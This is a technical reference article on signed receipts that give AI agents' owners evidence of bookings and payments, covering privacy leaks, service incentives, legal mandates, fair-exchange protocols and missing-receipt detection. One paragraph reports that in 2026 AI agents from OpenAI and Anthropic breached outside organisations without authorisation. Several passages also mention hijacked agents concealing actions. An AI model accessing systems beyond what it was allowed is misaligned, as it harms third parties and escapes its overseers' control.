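This works well for two companies with a contract, each of which keeps its own copy and can insist on a witness they both trust. It works less well for the owner of the hotel booking, who has no contract with the hotel about evidence and may have only the operator's word that the operator kept a bundle.

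### What an encrypted entry still reveals

Sello encrypts the body of a receipt but leaves the hotel's key identifier and the token hash readable, and the log adds a time. A competitor could count the receipts the hotel signs each hour to estimate its business from agents. Anyone could also group entries by token hash. If one token works at several services, this gives a timeline of one agent's visits to a hotel, an airline and a clinic, though without the owner's name.

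The services themselves can learn more. Figuera notes that anyone who holds the token can compute its hash and find every matching receipt. The protocol therefore requires at least 128 bits of unpredictable data in each token, so that a stranger can't guess it. But the agent gives the token to every service it uses, so the hotel could hash its copy, search the log and learn that the same customer's agent had also visited two rival hotels and a clinic.

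Figuera suggests private information retrieval as a possible remedy. These techniques let someone fetch an item from a database without the database's operator learning which one. Figuera expects significant overhead and has not built it. Private retrieval would hide the owner's searches from the log's operator, which is useful because looking up a reference reveals an interest in it. It would not stop the hotel from searching, since the hotel already knows the token and the headers are public.

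Issuing a separate token for each service would stop the hotel. The Chinese identity system for agents that He and colleagues describe uses a related idea, giving each service a different reference for the same person. They also point out a trade-off: the more actions leave a verified record, the more easily a service can link an agent's calls over time. With Sello, the owner would have to keep every token to find the receipts.

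A cruder solution is for the owner to download the whole log and try to decrypt every entry, which reveals nothing about what they are looking for and works even without the token. At 467 bytes each, a million receipts come to 467 MB. At the 0.28 milliseconds that Figuera measured for a full check, testing them all would take less than five minutes of processor time. That is feasible for a small log, but not for one that records every call that every agent makes.

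Hashes can leak too, if the original data is short or predictable. Suppose a hotel's booking request contains only a date, a length of stay, a room type and a rate. With 365 dates, 14 lengths, 10 room types and 2 rates, there are 102,200 possible requests. Anyone who sees the hash can recover the request by hashing every possibility, which takes about a tenth of a second at a million hashes a second.

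The standard defence against someone guessing the hashed data is to add a long random value before hashing and keep that value with the original. AP2 gets the same protection from the randomness in the hotel's signature. Sello encrypts its hashes, so the public cannot test guesses against them, but Figuera's design does not add a random value to the request. Someone with a delegated viewer key, who is meant to see only hashes, could therefore work out the details of a simple booking.

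### The lesson of signed email

The most serious objection to public receipts comes from email. Mail servers sign most outgoing messages using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) so that the receiving server can check which domain a message came from and filter out forgeries. The signature stays in the message after that check, and anyone with the old public key can verify it years later. In 2016, WikiLeaks used DKIM signatures to show that emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman were authentic.

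In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green asked Google to change its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old *private* keys. Anyone could then forge an old email, so the signature on a stolen one would no longer prove it was authentic. Green argued that senders had never agreed to leave lasting proof of what they wrote in private, and that such proof mainly helps thieves and blackmailers. But journalists and courts have good uses for proof that a document is authentic, and many people will believe a leaked email whether or not it has a valid signature.

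The objection is weaker for receipts in one respect, because a receipt exists to provide proof later. But the owner needs that proof only while a dispute is possible, perhaps for a year or two, and the signature lasts much longer. Receipts may also reveal more than emails do. An agent that handles someone's medical appointments, travel and payments would leave a signed record of much of that person's life.

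A public log makes this worse. With private records, a thief has to steal both the records and the key that decrypts them. With Sello, anyone can copy the encrypted receipts today, and the owner uses one long-term key for all of them. A thief who gets that key in ten years could read every receipt and prove that each is genuine. Anyone with a copy could do the same if advances in computing broke the encryption.

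The log also defeats Green's remedy. If the hotel published its old signing key after two years, anyone could then forge a receipt. But the log would show that the genuine receipts existed before the hotel published the key, when only the hotel could have signed them. The independent timestamps that protect the owner against a backdated receipt also prevent anyone from denying that a stolen receipt is genuine.

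The owner could destroy the decryption key. The encrypted entries would stay in the log, but nobody could read them unless the encryption failed or someone had copied the key. To do this and still read recent receipts, the owner would need a new key for each year or task. Sello's tokens could support that, since each token already contains the key that the service should use.

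## Whether services would issue receipts

A receipt that helps an AI agent's owner with a complaint is a lasting liability for the hotel that signed it, so hotels need a reason to sign.

### What each side wants signed

In the $480 dispute, the owner wants the hotel to sign the price and the cancellation terms. The hotel wants the agent to sign the request, so that the owner cannot later claim that nobody asked for the non-refundable rate. The operator wants the hotel's signature if the hotel misled the agent, but would be better off without it if the agent ignored the $300 limit.

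Services are less keen to sign receipts than agents' owners are to have them. For example, a receipt that only a hotel signs is stronger evidence against the hotel than for it, so it helps the agent's owner more, even if the hotel did nothing wrong.

Issuing receipts may add little risk for a hotel. Most hotels already email a confirmation with the price and terms, and their mail servers usually sign it with DKIM. That email gives the agent's owner most of what a receipt would, so few guests would choose a hotel for its receipts. By contrast, a company that sells data to agents, or a tool that deletes files, typically responds only to the agent, so a receipt would be the first record it had ever given the owner.

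### A model of the hotel's decision

The following model is this reference's own, and the figures in it are illustrative. A service gains from issuing receipts when

**s·m + q·G > c + p·L**

- *s* is the share of customers the service would lose if it did not issue receipts.
- *m* is its margin on each call.
- *q·G* is the expected gain per call from disputes that a receipt helps the service win: the chance of such a dispute times what winning is worth.
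- *c* is the cost of a receipt.
- *p·L* is the expected loss per call from disputes that a receipt makes the service lose.

Suppose the hotel makes $2 on each booking by an agent, and each receipt costs a tenth of a cent to issue. One booking in 2,000 leads to a $200 dispute that the hotel wins only because of the receipt, which saves it an average of $0.10 per booking. One in 1,000 leads to a $200 dispute that it loses only because of the receipt, which costs it an average of $0.20 per booking. Receipts therefore cost the hotel a net $0.101 per booking, so it should issue them if more than about 5% of customers would otherwise go elsewhere.

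The cost of the receipt hardly affects this result. The processor time and storage that Figuera measured for each one cost far less than a tenth of a cent. Most of *c* would be the cost of managing keys, submitting to logs and paying staff. The other terms matter much more:

| Situation | m | q·G | c | p·L | Share of customers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $2 | $0.10 | $0.001 | $0.20 | 5.05% |
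| Arbitrators give the receipt no weight in the hotel's favour | $2 | $0 | $0.001 | $0.20 | 10.05% |
| The receipt contains the agent's signed request, which helps the hotel win more disputes | $2 | $0.20 | $0.001 | $0.20 | 0.05% |
| The hotel refunds guests when it is in the wrong | $2 | $0.10 | $0.001 | $0.05 | None |
| A data query sold for two cents | $0.01 | $0 | $0.001 | $0 | 10% |

The third row suggests that the best way to get a hotel to sign is to have the agent sign first, which gives the hotel evidence it could not have written itself.

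In the fourth row, the hotel gains from receipts even if no customer cares about them. *p·L* includes only disputes that the receipt decides, so a hotel that would have refunded the guest anyway has few of them, while one that relies on guests having no proof has many. If receipts helped honest services win disputes, those services would adopt them first, and refusing to issue them would start to look suspicious. But *q·G* is probably close to zero today, because no card network or arbitration body appears to give agent receipts any special weight.

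The last row is closer to what agents mostly buy through x402. x402station, a company that probes x402 services, reports in *State of x402* (2026) that the median price in April was one cent a call and that genuine prices clustered around two cents. At that price, neither side would argue over a refund, so whether a seller issues receipts depends on what they cost. If a receipt cost a hundredth of a cent, the seller would need only 1% of its customers to care about receipts.

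The model treats *s* as a fixed number, but *s* depends on what other services do. If no hotel issues receipts, a guest who wants one can't get it by switching hotels, and *s* is zero for every hotel. The first hotel to issue them might attract those guests, but only if their agents look for receipts when they compare hotels, and agents have no reason to do that while no hotel offers them.

### How many services issue receipts now

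Figuera calls the lack of incentive Sello's "most fundamental" limitation and, in a draft dated 30 May 2026, puts adoption at zero. Figuera says services "wouldn't" issue receipts in 2026, because there is no legal mandate, commercial pressure or demand from users. In the model, both *s* and *q·G* are therefore zero, which leaves only costs.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of services that issue agent receipts of any kind. The best available figures are for sellers that use x402 and so could issue receipts. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, reports that in mid-May the directory x402scan tracked 1,853 servers and another, agentic.market, listed 767 services. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (September 2026) still treats signed receipts as an optional extension. Based on the published evidence, the number of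 x402 sellers that issue them could be anywhere from a handful to several hundred.

Payment totals do not show whether services would issue receipts. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured payments made through the x402 protocol on the Base blockchain and took a rougher census on Solana. It concludes that the protocol's hundreds of millions of payments, which supporters cite as proof that agents already buy and sell on a large scale, do not measure adoption, because an interested party can inflate the total at almost no cost. The facilitator pays the blockchain's fee, and nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment, so a seller can buy from itself.

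A count of receipts would have the same weakness, since a seller could sign a receipt for every payment it made to itself. A similar problem has already appeared in XAIP, where agents and their callers sign records. xkumakichi warns that one caller may produce most of the records about a tool, and reports that this first happened in the public data of XAIP's own reference software. A better measure of adoption would be the number of services whose receipts reach owners unconnected with them.

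### Requiring receipts by law

Figuera suggests that services could adopt receipts if the law required them, if payment systems settled only with services that issued them, or if customers were willing to pay more for them.

Figuera cites two duties in the European Union's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for six months. Figuera argues that Sello or something like it would become mandatory if the European Commission or a similar body specified a receipt format.

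Neither duty applies to the hotel. Article 12 covers the provider of an AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. Article 26 covers the deployer, which uses the system in the course of its work. In the hotel case, the provider would be the operator, and the deployer would perhaps be the owner, if the owner is a business. The hotel does not become a provider or deployer by answering an agent's request. If it answered with an AI system of its own, it would have to keep logs only if that system were high-risk, and it would not have to give the guest a copy.

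The Act also limits the high-risk category to particular uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so an agent that books hotel rooms would normally fall outside it. Even the operator of a high-risk agent could meet the logging duty with the kind of internal trace that Figuera considers untrustworthy.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had also postponed these high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

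The Act could still have an indirect effect. A bank that runs a high-risk agent might require receipts in its contracts with outside services, to show a regulator that its logs match someone else's. *x402 Cryptographic Receipts* (Serafini, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, makes a similar case from the auditor's side. After an x402 payment, an auditor has only the facilitator's reference and has to contact the facilitator to check it. The draft proposes a receipt that the auditor could verify alone. This would make audits easier, but the draft cannot oblige anyone to issue receipts.

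Laws have succeeded in creating receipts when they applied directly to the receiving party. Italy's certified email system, *posta elettronica certificata*, is an example. The sender's provider signs a notice when it accepts a message, and the recipient's provider signs another when the message reaches the recipient's mailbox, whether or not anyone opens it. A 2005 decree gave these messages the legal force of a registered letter with a return receipt. In 2008 the government made a certified address compulsory for companies, members of regulated professions and public bodies, and gave existing companies three years to get one. By the early 2020s, Italy had more than ten million certified mailboxes.

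The Italian design avoids the hotel's dilemma by having a regulated provider sign the receipts. Once a company has a certified mailbox, it cannot refuse a receipt for an unwelcome message. A similar law could require hotels to accept agents' requests through a registered intermediary. This would establish whether a request arrived but little else. To document the hotel's answer, the hotel would have to send it back through the same system, and a process designed for formal letters might be too slow or expensive for an agent that makes thousands of small calls a day.

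### What tax receipts show about asking

Value-added tax, by contrast, gives the buyer a reason to ask for a receipt. A firm pays tax on its sales minus its purchases, so it wants receipts for everything it buys. Its supplier would prefer to report a smaller sale, but the buyer's receipt would expose the difference in an audit. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials of policies, this supposed ability to enforce itself helped the tax spread from 47 countries in 1990 to 166 in 2016.

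Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested the idea in two randomised experiments with the Chilean tax authority. In the first, the authority sent about 102,000 firms letters suggesting a higher chance of an audit, and sent none to about 307,000 others. The median tax that the letter group declared rose by about 12%, then fell back to the other group's level over about 15 months. The rise was much weaker for sales to other firms than for sales to consumers. Pomeranz concludes that receipts had already deterred much of the evasion between firms, so there was less for the letters to reduce. Consumers cannot deduct the tax, so they have no reason to ask for a receipt, which made sales to them easier to hide.

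The second experiment covered 5,600 very small firms that the authority suspected of evasion. The authority told a randomly chosen half in advance that it would audit them. Their suppliers then paid more tax, but their customers did not. The theory predicts this because a firm that expects an audit needs proper receipts from its suppliers. Because of administrative delays and a large earthquake, the authority audited only about 27% of the firms, though the two halves remained similar in most respects.

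An agent's owner can be in the position of either a Chilean firm or a Chilean shopper. A company whose auditors reject any expense without a signed receipt would be like the firm, and its agents would insist on one. A private guest is like the shopper, with no use for a receipt until something goes wrong. Even between firms, Pomeranz found that the system had not worked well among the suspected evaders until the tax authority threatened to check. The experiments measured the tax that firms declared rather than the number of receipts they issued, so they offer only indirect evidence about what makes a seller sign.

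Chile's receipt system had advantages that agent receipts lack. Sellers already had a legal duty to issue receipts, and tax officials regularly visited shops to check that they did.

### Making payment or access depend on a receipt

Figuera's second route relies on a powerful intermediary rather than a law. If a payment system settled only with services that issued receipts, a service that refused would lose every customer who paid that way. Figuera describes this as a problem of market design more than of protocol design.

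The protocols would also need some redesign, because sellers currently get paid before they issue a receipt. An x402 server signs its receipt after a successful payment. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* also models a protocol in which the server creates a payment receipt only after confirming settlement, then returns it with whatever the agent bought. A seller that already has the money loses nothing on that sale by omitting the receipt. To pressure sellers to issue receipts, the payment system would have to hold the money until the receipt arrived, or refuse future payments to a seller that had left one out.

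Agents could also press sellers to issue receipts by refusing to pay any server that sends an unsigned price offer. When a seller turns on signed receipts in x402, its server signs its offers too. A signed offer does not guarantee a receipt, but it shows that the seller has installed the software to issue one.

Any such rule has to be strict. Alshammari and Bahsi tested a verifier that could treat the recipient's receipt as optional or required. With the optional setting, it accepted all 100 test cases with a missing receipt. If every arbitrator and payment company used that setting, a hotel could leave out receipts without consequence.

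xkumakichi suggests that payment protocols could demand a set of recent records from an agent before letting it pay, and require the caller's co-signature above a certain value. This would give agents a strong reason to collect XAIP records. However, those records carry the signatures of the agent and its caller, so the rule would not give the hotel any reason to sign.

A subtler option for card networks is to change who loses a dispute when evidence is missing. In October 2015 the large American networks moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side, the bank or the merchant, had not adopted chip technology. A similar rule for agents would make a hotel without a receipt lose by default. That would raise *q·G* in the model, because the hotel would then need a receipt to win disputes it could previously have won without one.

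### Chrome and certificate logs

The clearest precedent for a powerful intermediary requiring receipts is Google's Chrome browser. From 2015, it displayed a company's name in the address bar only if the certificate authority had submitted the site's certificate to public logs. Chrome later required every new public certificate issued after 30 April 2018 to have valid signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), which are the logs' signed receipts. From July 2018, it showed a full-page warning if a site's certificate broke the rule. Chrome had roughly 60% of browser use at the time, so most visitors' browsers would have rejected certificates from an authority that refused. Nearly all authorities complied.

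Certificate authorities logged their certificates even though the logs could harm them. In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's own domains without permission. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold that part of its business in 2017. *p·L* represents this kind of loss, and authorities accepted the risk because they would otherwise have lost almost all their customers.

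The comparison with agents is weaker in three respects. No company controls as large a share of agents' requests as Chrome had of web browsing. A browser can check for an SCT before the visitor types anything, whereas a receipt for a booking does not exist until the hotel has made the booking. A browser maker has little to lose if a log exposes a bad certificate, but an operator that insisted on receipts would also be collecting evidence of its own agents' mistakes.

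### Large retailers and their suppliers

Companies already exchange signed receipts on a large scale because powerful buyers wanted them. In 2002 Walmart told its suppliers to send and receive orders and invoices over the internet with a standard called AS2, and other large retailers made similar demands. Under AS2, the sender can request a signed receipt from the recipient's software with a hash of the document as it arrived, which lets the sender prove that the recipient got that exact document. Suppliers sign for Walmart's orders, and Walmart signs for their invoices.

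This is the closest match to a counterparty receipt, because the party that receives the request signs. A supplier that refused could lose its entire account with Walmart, which would be worth far more than any saving on software or disputes.

The notice also commits the recipient to very little, since it confirms that the document arrived intact but does not accept the order, which takes a separate message. A hotel might agree to this receipt much sooner than to one that also covers its terms, because the hotel could lose fewer disputes over it. Alshammari and Bahsi's admission receipt is similarly limited, recording only that the recipient let a message in. The customer with the $480 room would still need the hotel's signed reply to win the dispute about cancellation.

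A company that books thousands of hotel nights a year could probably get receipts written into its contract, as Walmart did, but a private guest could not. Private guests might still benefit later, because a hotel that has built the system for corporate customers can issue receipts to anyone at almost no extra cost. The hotel might choose not to, since receipts could make it lose more disputes with private guests, who have less power to insist on them.

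### Customers who prefer services with receipts

In Figuera's third route, owners trust services more if they issue receipts, and pay them higher prices. x402's documentation similarly tells sellers that signed receipts will make new clients more likely to use their services. Figuera admits that this route would be slow, because owners would first have to learn to value receipts.

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to speed up a similar process by paying shoppers to ask for receipts. It launched its *Nota Fiscal Paulista* programme in October 2007, when its finance secretary claimed that retailers were evading tax on about 60% of their sales. A shopper gave the cashier a taxpayer number, and the shop had to send the receipt to the tax authority. The shopper got back part of the tax and could enter a monthly lottery, with one ticket for every $50 spent. Shoppers could also check online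 whether a shop had reported their purchases, and complain if it had not.

*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) compared retailers with wholesalers, which were less exposed to the programme because they sell mostly to other firms. The programme raised the revenue that retailers reported by at least 21% over four years, and the state collected 9.3% more tax even after paying for the rewards. Winning as little as $5 in the lottery led people to ask for receipts more often for at least six months. The first complaint against a shop led it to report 7% more receipts and 3% more revenue.

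São Paulo could pay for its rewards to shoppers who asked for receipts out of the tax it recovered. Nobody collects comparable revenue when a hotel gives an AI agent a receipt, but an insurer that covered agents' mistakes might offer a discount to owners who kept the receipts.

A seller can also pay customers to go without a receipt. In Naritomi's model, a shop that wants to keep evading tax offers the shopper a discount worth at least as much as the reward. The shop loses money and spends effort on every sale, and any shopper who takes the deal could report it. The programme accordingly had larger effects in sectors with many customers and small purchases. A hotel dealing with software would face none of these obstacles. It could list the same room at $480 with a receipt and $470 without, which would be legal and so give customers nothing to report, and an agent told to find the cheapest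 room would take the $470 offer.

Software also makes it easy to ask for receipts. A shopper in São Paulo had to remember to give a number at every till, but an agent instructed to look for signed offers can check every hotel with no extra effort. A single default setting in a popular agent could raise *s* from zero to well above the 5% in the example. The operator would normally choose that setting, and its incentives are mixed because receipts would show when its agent broke a limit. A company that runs its own purchasing agents doesn't have this conflict, because it is both owner and operator, and its auditors could use the receipts.

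## Missing receipts

An owner who can't find a receipt for the $480 room learns very little from its absence. The hotel may not issue receipts, or it may have skipped this one. The agent's software may have deleted the receipt, or the receipt may be in a log whose operator left it out of the search results.

### Who gains from a missing receipt

| Why the owner has no receipt | Who causes it | What that party gains | Where it can happen |
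|---|---|---|---|
| The action touched no participating service | The operator, or a hijacked agent | No outside record of the action | Every scheme |
| The hotel did not issue it | The hotel | No signed admission of the price and terms | Every scheme in which the hotel signs |
| The agent's side received it and dropped it | The operator, or a hijacked agent | The owner does not see a broken limit | x402, AP2 |
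| The log holds it but does not show it | The log's operator, or whoever runs its search index | Little directly, though the hotel or the agent's operator might pay for the favour | Sello |

Figuera calls the case in the top row the "suppression attack". The name is misleading because it suggests that somebody hid a receipt, when none was due. If the log returns nothing, the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle all day or acted somewhere else. In the other three cases, a receipt was due and somebody withheld it.

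Receipts can also go missing by accident. A hotel's background job can fail before it reaches the log, and an agent's software can crash before it saves a reply. A card statement helps a little because it shows the $480 charge even if nobody signed for the booking, but an email sent to the wrong client doesn't appear on one.

In Sello, the hotel publishes the receipt directly to the log, so the agent's side cannot drop it, but the owner then depends on the log's operator to return it.

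In 2026 some agents accessed outside systems without authorisation. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. No receipt was due in these cases, because the agents had no authorisation for a service to acknowledge.

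### Why the two parties cannot make the exchange fair

A hotel has more reason to sign a receipt if it gets the agent's signed request in return, but one side has to send its signature first. If the agent does, the hotel can keep the signed request, take the booking and not sign a receipt, and if the hotel does, the operator can keep the receipt and withhold the agent's signature.

Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. An exchange is fair if, at the end, either both sides have what they expected or neither has gained anything. In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner retell their proof by contradiction in *Fair Exchange*.

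No protocol can guarantee a fair ending without outside help. For the exchange to finish, some message must be the first to give the agent a usable receipt. A hotel that distrusts the agent will send that message only if it already has a usable signed request from an earlier one. The hotel can therefore stop just before sending the message that completes the receipt, when it has what it wanted and the agent does not.

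The argument also holds when messages arrive within a known time. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for this synchronous model, that no solution exists unless there is an identified party that everyone can trust from the start. With a deadline, the agent would know that the hotel had stopped, but the hotel would still have the signature.

*Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) credits a 1999 report by Pagnia and Gärtner with showing that fair exchange is impossible without a trusted third party, and calls this a "foundational truth". It adds that the third party need not be a bank or even be online, because a tamper-resistant chip in a user's device can serve as one. A hotel could similarly install a sealed module that signs a receipt for each booking it processes. The agent's owner would then have to trust the module's maker, and trust the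 hotel to send every booking through it.

There is a partial escape. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, describe the 1980 result more narrowly than Pagnia and colleagues do. On their account it covers protocols in which a single message takes the recipient from not knowing one bit of the signature to being able to compute all of it. Their own protocol releases the signatures gradually:

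1. Each side prepares a set of secret keys, arranged in pairs. Both agree that anyone who can show both keys of any one pair holds the other side's signature.
2. Each side obtains one key from every pair, through a technique called oblivious transfer, which prevents the sender from learning which of the two arrived.
3. The two sides take turns revealing one more bit of every key.

A side that reveals false bits is likely to contradict a key the other side already has. The chance of cheating successfully shrinks exponentially with the number of pairs. If either side quits near the end, both can find the remaining bits by trial and error, and the side that is one bit behind must do about twice as much work.

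The protocol assumes that the two sides have roughly equal computing power. A hotel chain with 1,000 times the agent's computing power could quit when it has an hour of searching left, and the agent would need about six weeks to finish its own search. Taking turns is also slow. With 128-bit keys and 50 milliseconds for each round trip, the last stage alone would take more than six seconds, which is tolerable for a hotel booking but not for a data query that costs a cent.

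### Zhou and Gollmann's protocol

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, accept that a third party is necessary and try to give it as little to do as possible. For a booking, their protocol would run as follows:

1. The agent encrypts its request with a fresh key. It sends the hotel the encrypted request, a random label for this exchange and a signature over both.
2. The hotel cannot read the request yet. It signs a statement that it received this encrypted text under this label, and sends the statement to the agent.
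3. The agent signs the key and the label and sends them to the third party.
4. The third party checks the agent's signature, signs the key and the label itself, and puts the result in a public directory.
5. The hotel and the agent each fetch the result.

The agent can now show a judge the hotel's signature on the encrypted text and the third party's signature on the key, which together prove that the hotel had everything it needed to read the request. The hotel can prove that the agent sent the request by showing the agent's signature on the encrypted text and the same third-party signature on the key.

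Neither side gains by quitting. If the hotel refuses to sign in step 2, the agent keeps the key, so the hotel can't read the booking request and the owner can try another hotel. If the agent quits after step 2, it has a receipt for an unreadable text, which doesn't count as evidence because the third party never published a key.

Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, checked these claims with a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof. Their model allows any number of participants, who may run several sessions at once and quit at any point. They proved, for instance, that a hotel can hold the agent's signature on the encrypted text only if the agent sent it. They acknowledge that the model could be too abstract, and that the agent gets a slightly weaker guarantee than the hotel, because the agent's evidence shows only that the hotel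 could fetch the key, not that it did. But a hotel that never fetches the key has no evidence of its own.

In the diagram in Bella and Paulson's paper, the hotel's signature in step 2 covers the agent's name and the label but not the encrypted text, so an agent could pair that signature with a different request. The signature does cover the encrypted text in their formal model and in the version in *Automatic Methods for Analyzing Non-Repudiation Protocols with an Active Intruder* (2007).

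The protocol proves that the hotel received a request, but the owner of the $480 room mostly cares about the hotel's answer. The two sides could run the protocol again in the other direction, with the hotel's reply as the message, and the agent would get the hotel's signature on the price and terms. Each booking would then need two visits to the third party, and the operator could still delete the evidence because the agent's side holds it.

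### A third party that acts only after a failure

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, keep the third party out of every exchange that goes well. Their method relies on verifiable encryption. The hotel locks its signed receipt so that only the third party can open it, and attaches a proof that the locked package really contains a valid signature on the agreed text. A simple version would run like this:

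1. The agent and the hotel agree on the text of the request and of the receipt.
2. The hotel sends the locked receipt with its proof.
3. The agent checks the proof and sends its signed request.
4. The hotel sends the receipt unlocked.

If the hotel stops responding after step 3, the agent sends the locked receipt and its own signed request to the third party. The third party unlocks the receipt for the agent and keeps the request for the hotel to collect. If the agent stops responding after step 2, the hotel asks the third party to cancel, and the third party then refuses to unlock that receipt. If the third party has already unlocked it for the agent, it gives the hotel the signed request instead.

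Either side can therefore finish the exchange without the other's cooperation. Earlier protocols of this type relied on a timeout, which left one side waiting too long if it was long and exposed the other to cheating if it was short. The protocol by Asokan and colleagues needs no timeout. They report that a typical exchange takes a few rounds and a few kilobytes, and that it works with common signature schemes unmodified, so the hotel would not have to change how it signs.

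The third party still has to be honest and reachable. Pagnia and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, it must store its records so that they survive a crash and must eventually answer every request. A third party colluding with the hotel could cancel every exchange at the hotel's request after the agent had signed.

Card payments offer a cruder version of the same protection. Pagnia and colleagues advise that if a trustee can take back one party's item, that party should send first. A card payment can be reversed for some weeks, so an agent could pay first and have the card network reverse the charge if no receipt came. No network yet appears to treat a missing agent receipt as grounds for a reversal. Once an x402 payment settles on a blockchain, ordinarily nobody can reverse it, so the agent would need the receipt, or a locked version of it, before paying.

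All of these arrangements deal with a hotel that adopts receipts and then withholds its signature, but they don't help with hotels that never adopt receipts.

### What a hotel's silence can prove

If there is no third party and the hotel doesn't answer, the agent cannot tell whether the hotel has stopped or the network is slow, at least when there is no limit on how long messages can take to arrive.

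*PeerReview*, a 2007 system by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, detects misbehaving computers in a network that no single party controls. Each computer records every message it sends or receives in a hash chain, and attaches a signed hash of its latest entry to each message it sends. The recipient has to return a signed acknowledgement. If none arrives, the sender passes the message to the recipient's witnesses, which are other computers that audit the recipient. The witnesses then forward the message and ask for the acknowledgement themselves.

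The other computers mark a silent computer as *suspected* until it answers. They mark a computer as *exposed* only if they have proof that anyone can check, such as two signed log entries that contradict each other or a log that the correct software could not have produced. An honest computer with a bad connection may be suspected for a while, but nobody can expose it. A computer that never answers again stays suspected forever, and nobody ever proves that it did anything wrong.

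A hotel's failure to reply proves no more than a computer's, but an arbitrator may still give it some weight if the agent's owner can show that the hotel was asked for a receipt. An independent witness could ask the hotel for the receipt three times in a week and sign a record of the result. The hotel would have to issue the receipt, sign a statement that it knows of no such booking, or leave the witnessed requests unanswered. A signed denial would be very useful to the owner, because the payment processor has a record that the hotel charged this card $480 at 14:02.

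A missing receipt is stronger evidence when it breaks an earlier signed promise, such as the one in an SCT. A hotel could make a similar promise in the signed offer it sends before payment: "If you book this room, we will publish a receipt within an hour." x402's signed offers include an expiry time but no such promise. With one, the owner could show a breach by combining the offer, the processor's record and the absence of a receipt. The cause might still be a broken server, but the hotel would have to explain why the receipt was missing.

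The hotel could refuse to sign the promise, but a refusal at that stage is much less harmful because the agent still has the owner's money and can book elsewhere.

### Numbers and heartbeats

If the hotel numbers the receipts it issues under each token, an owner who finds numbers 1, 2 and 4 knows that someone has lost or hidden number 3. Sello's receipt format lets the service add its own fields, so a hotel could include the number without changing the protocol.

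Numbering works well for detecting receipts that an agent deletes or a log leaves out. It can't detect an omission by the hotel itself, which can skip a receipt and give its number to the next one, as an operator can in Emirdag's scheme. It also doesn't reveal a missing last receipt, and the last booking is often the one in dispute.

Agents could number their requests too. Ordinary code that the language model cannot reach would add and sign each number, and hotels would copy it into their receipts. A jump from 11 to 13 would then mean that request 12 went somewhere that issued no receipt. This would catch a hijacked agent that uses an unlisted service, if every request has to pass through that code. An operator that controls the code could skip the numbering for any request it wants to hide.

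Figuera sketches another remedy, heartbeat receipts. The agent's access token would name a group of services, the "anchor set", that must each issue a receipt at set intervals during a session, even if the agent has not called them. A missing heartbeat would be evidence that something had gone wrong. Figuera has not built this, and concedes that an operator could drop the heartbeat traffic. Sending some heartbeats straight to the owner would partly fix this.

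Heartbeats are a poor defence against the attack Figuera proposes them for, because an agent that wants to hide a booking can use a hotel outside the anchor set while every anchor service truthfully goes on issuing empty receipts. Heartbeats would do more to solve the missing last receipt. If each one included a running total, such as "four receipts so far under this token", the owner could notice that only three had arrived, and a hotel that wanted to hide the fourth would have to keep signing a false total.

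Heartbeats would add a lot of data to the logs. At Sello's 467 bytes each, one heartbeat a minute comes to about 670 kilobytes a day for each service. A million agents with ten anchor services each would add about 6.7 terabytes a day. If owners only needed to find gaps within a day, services could send heartbeats hourly, at a sixtieth of the volume.

### Getting a log to show everything it holds

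An inclusion proof shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that the log's operator returned every receipt matching the owner's search. If twenty receipts match and the operator returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check.

Figuera lists three reasons an owner's search might miss a receipt. The log's operator may leave out an entry, by accident or on purpose. The entry may be in the log's tree but missing from the separate index used for searches. Or the owner may have searched the wrong log. The second is already a practical problem for Sello because Rekor, its reference log, does not index arbitrary header fields, so a search by token reference may need extra infrastructure. According to its documentation, the software that connects Sello to Rekor helps owners find receipts but does not prove that they have found all of them.

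If a hotel publishes each receipt in several logs, one dishonest operator can't hide it without the others' help, but the owner has to search every log. Each Sello receipt contains the address of only one log, so a hotel that used three logs would have to sign three envelopes, which takes a little over a millisecond of computing in total.

A log's operator could also sign its answers to searches, stating that these are all the entries with this token reference among the first million. The signature doesn't guarantee that the answer is complete, but it makes a false answer risky. If the owner later obtains an inclusion proof for a matching entry at position 640,000, the proof and the signed answer together show that the operator lied. The hotel received such a proof when it published the receipt, but it would have no reason to share it if it wanted the receipt to stay missing. The operator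 could go further and keep a second tree, sorted by token reference, in which a short proof can show that an entry is absent. Some systems that publish people's encryption keys already use such trees.

The most thorough remedy is a **full scan**. Someone who downloads every entry can recompute the tree's root and compare it with the root the witnesses signed. The two will not match if the operator left out even one entry. An owner can do this alone only while the log is small. A log that received a billion receipts a day would grow by 467 gigabytes a day, so owners would have to share the work. Token references are readable, so a monitoring company could scan the log and sort the entries for its customers without decrypting anything, but it would learn which tokens they care about.

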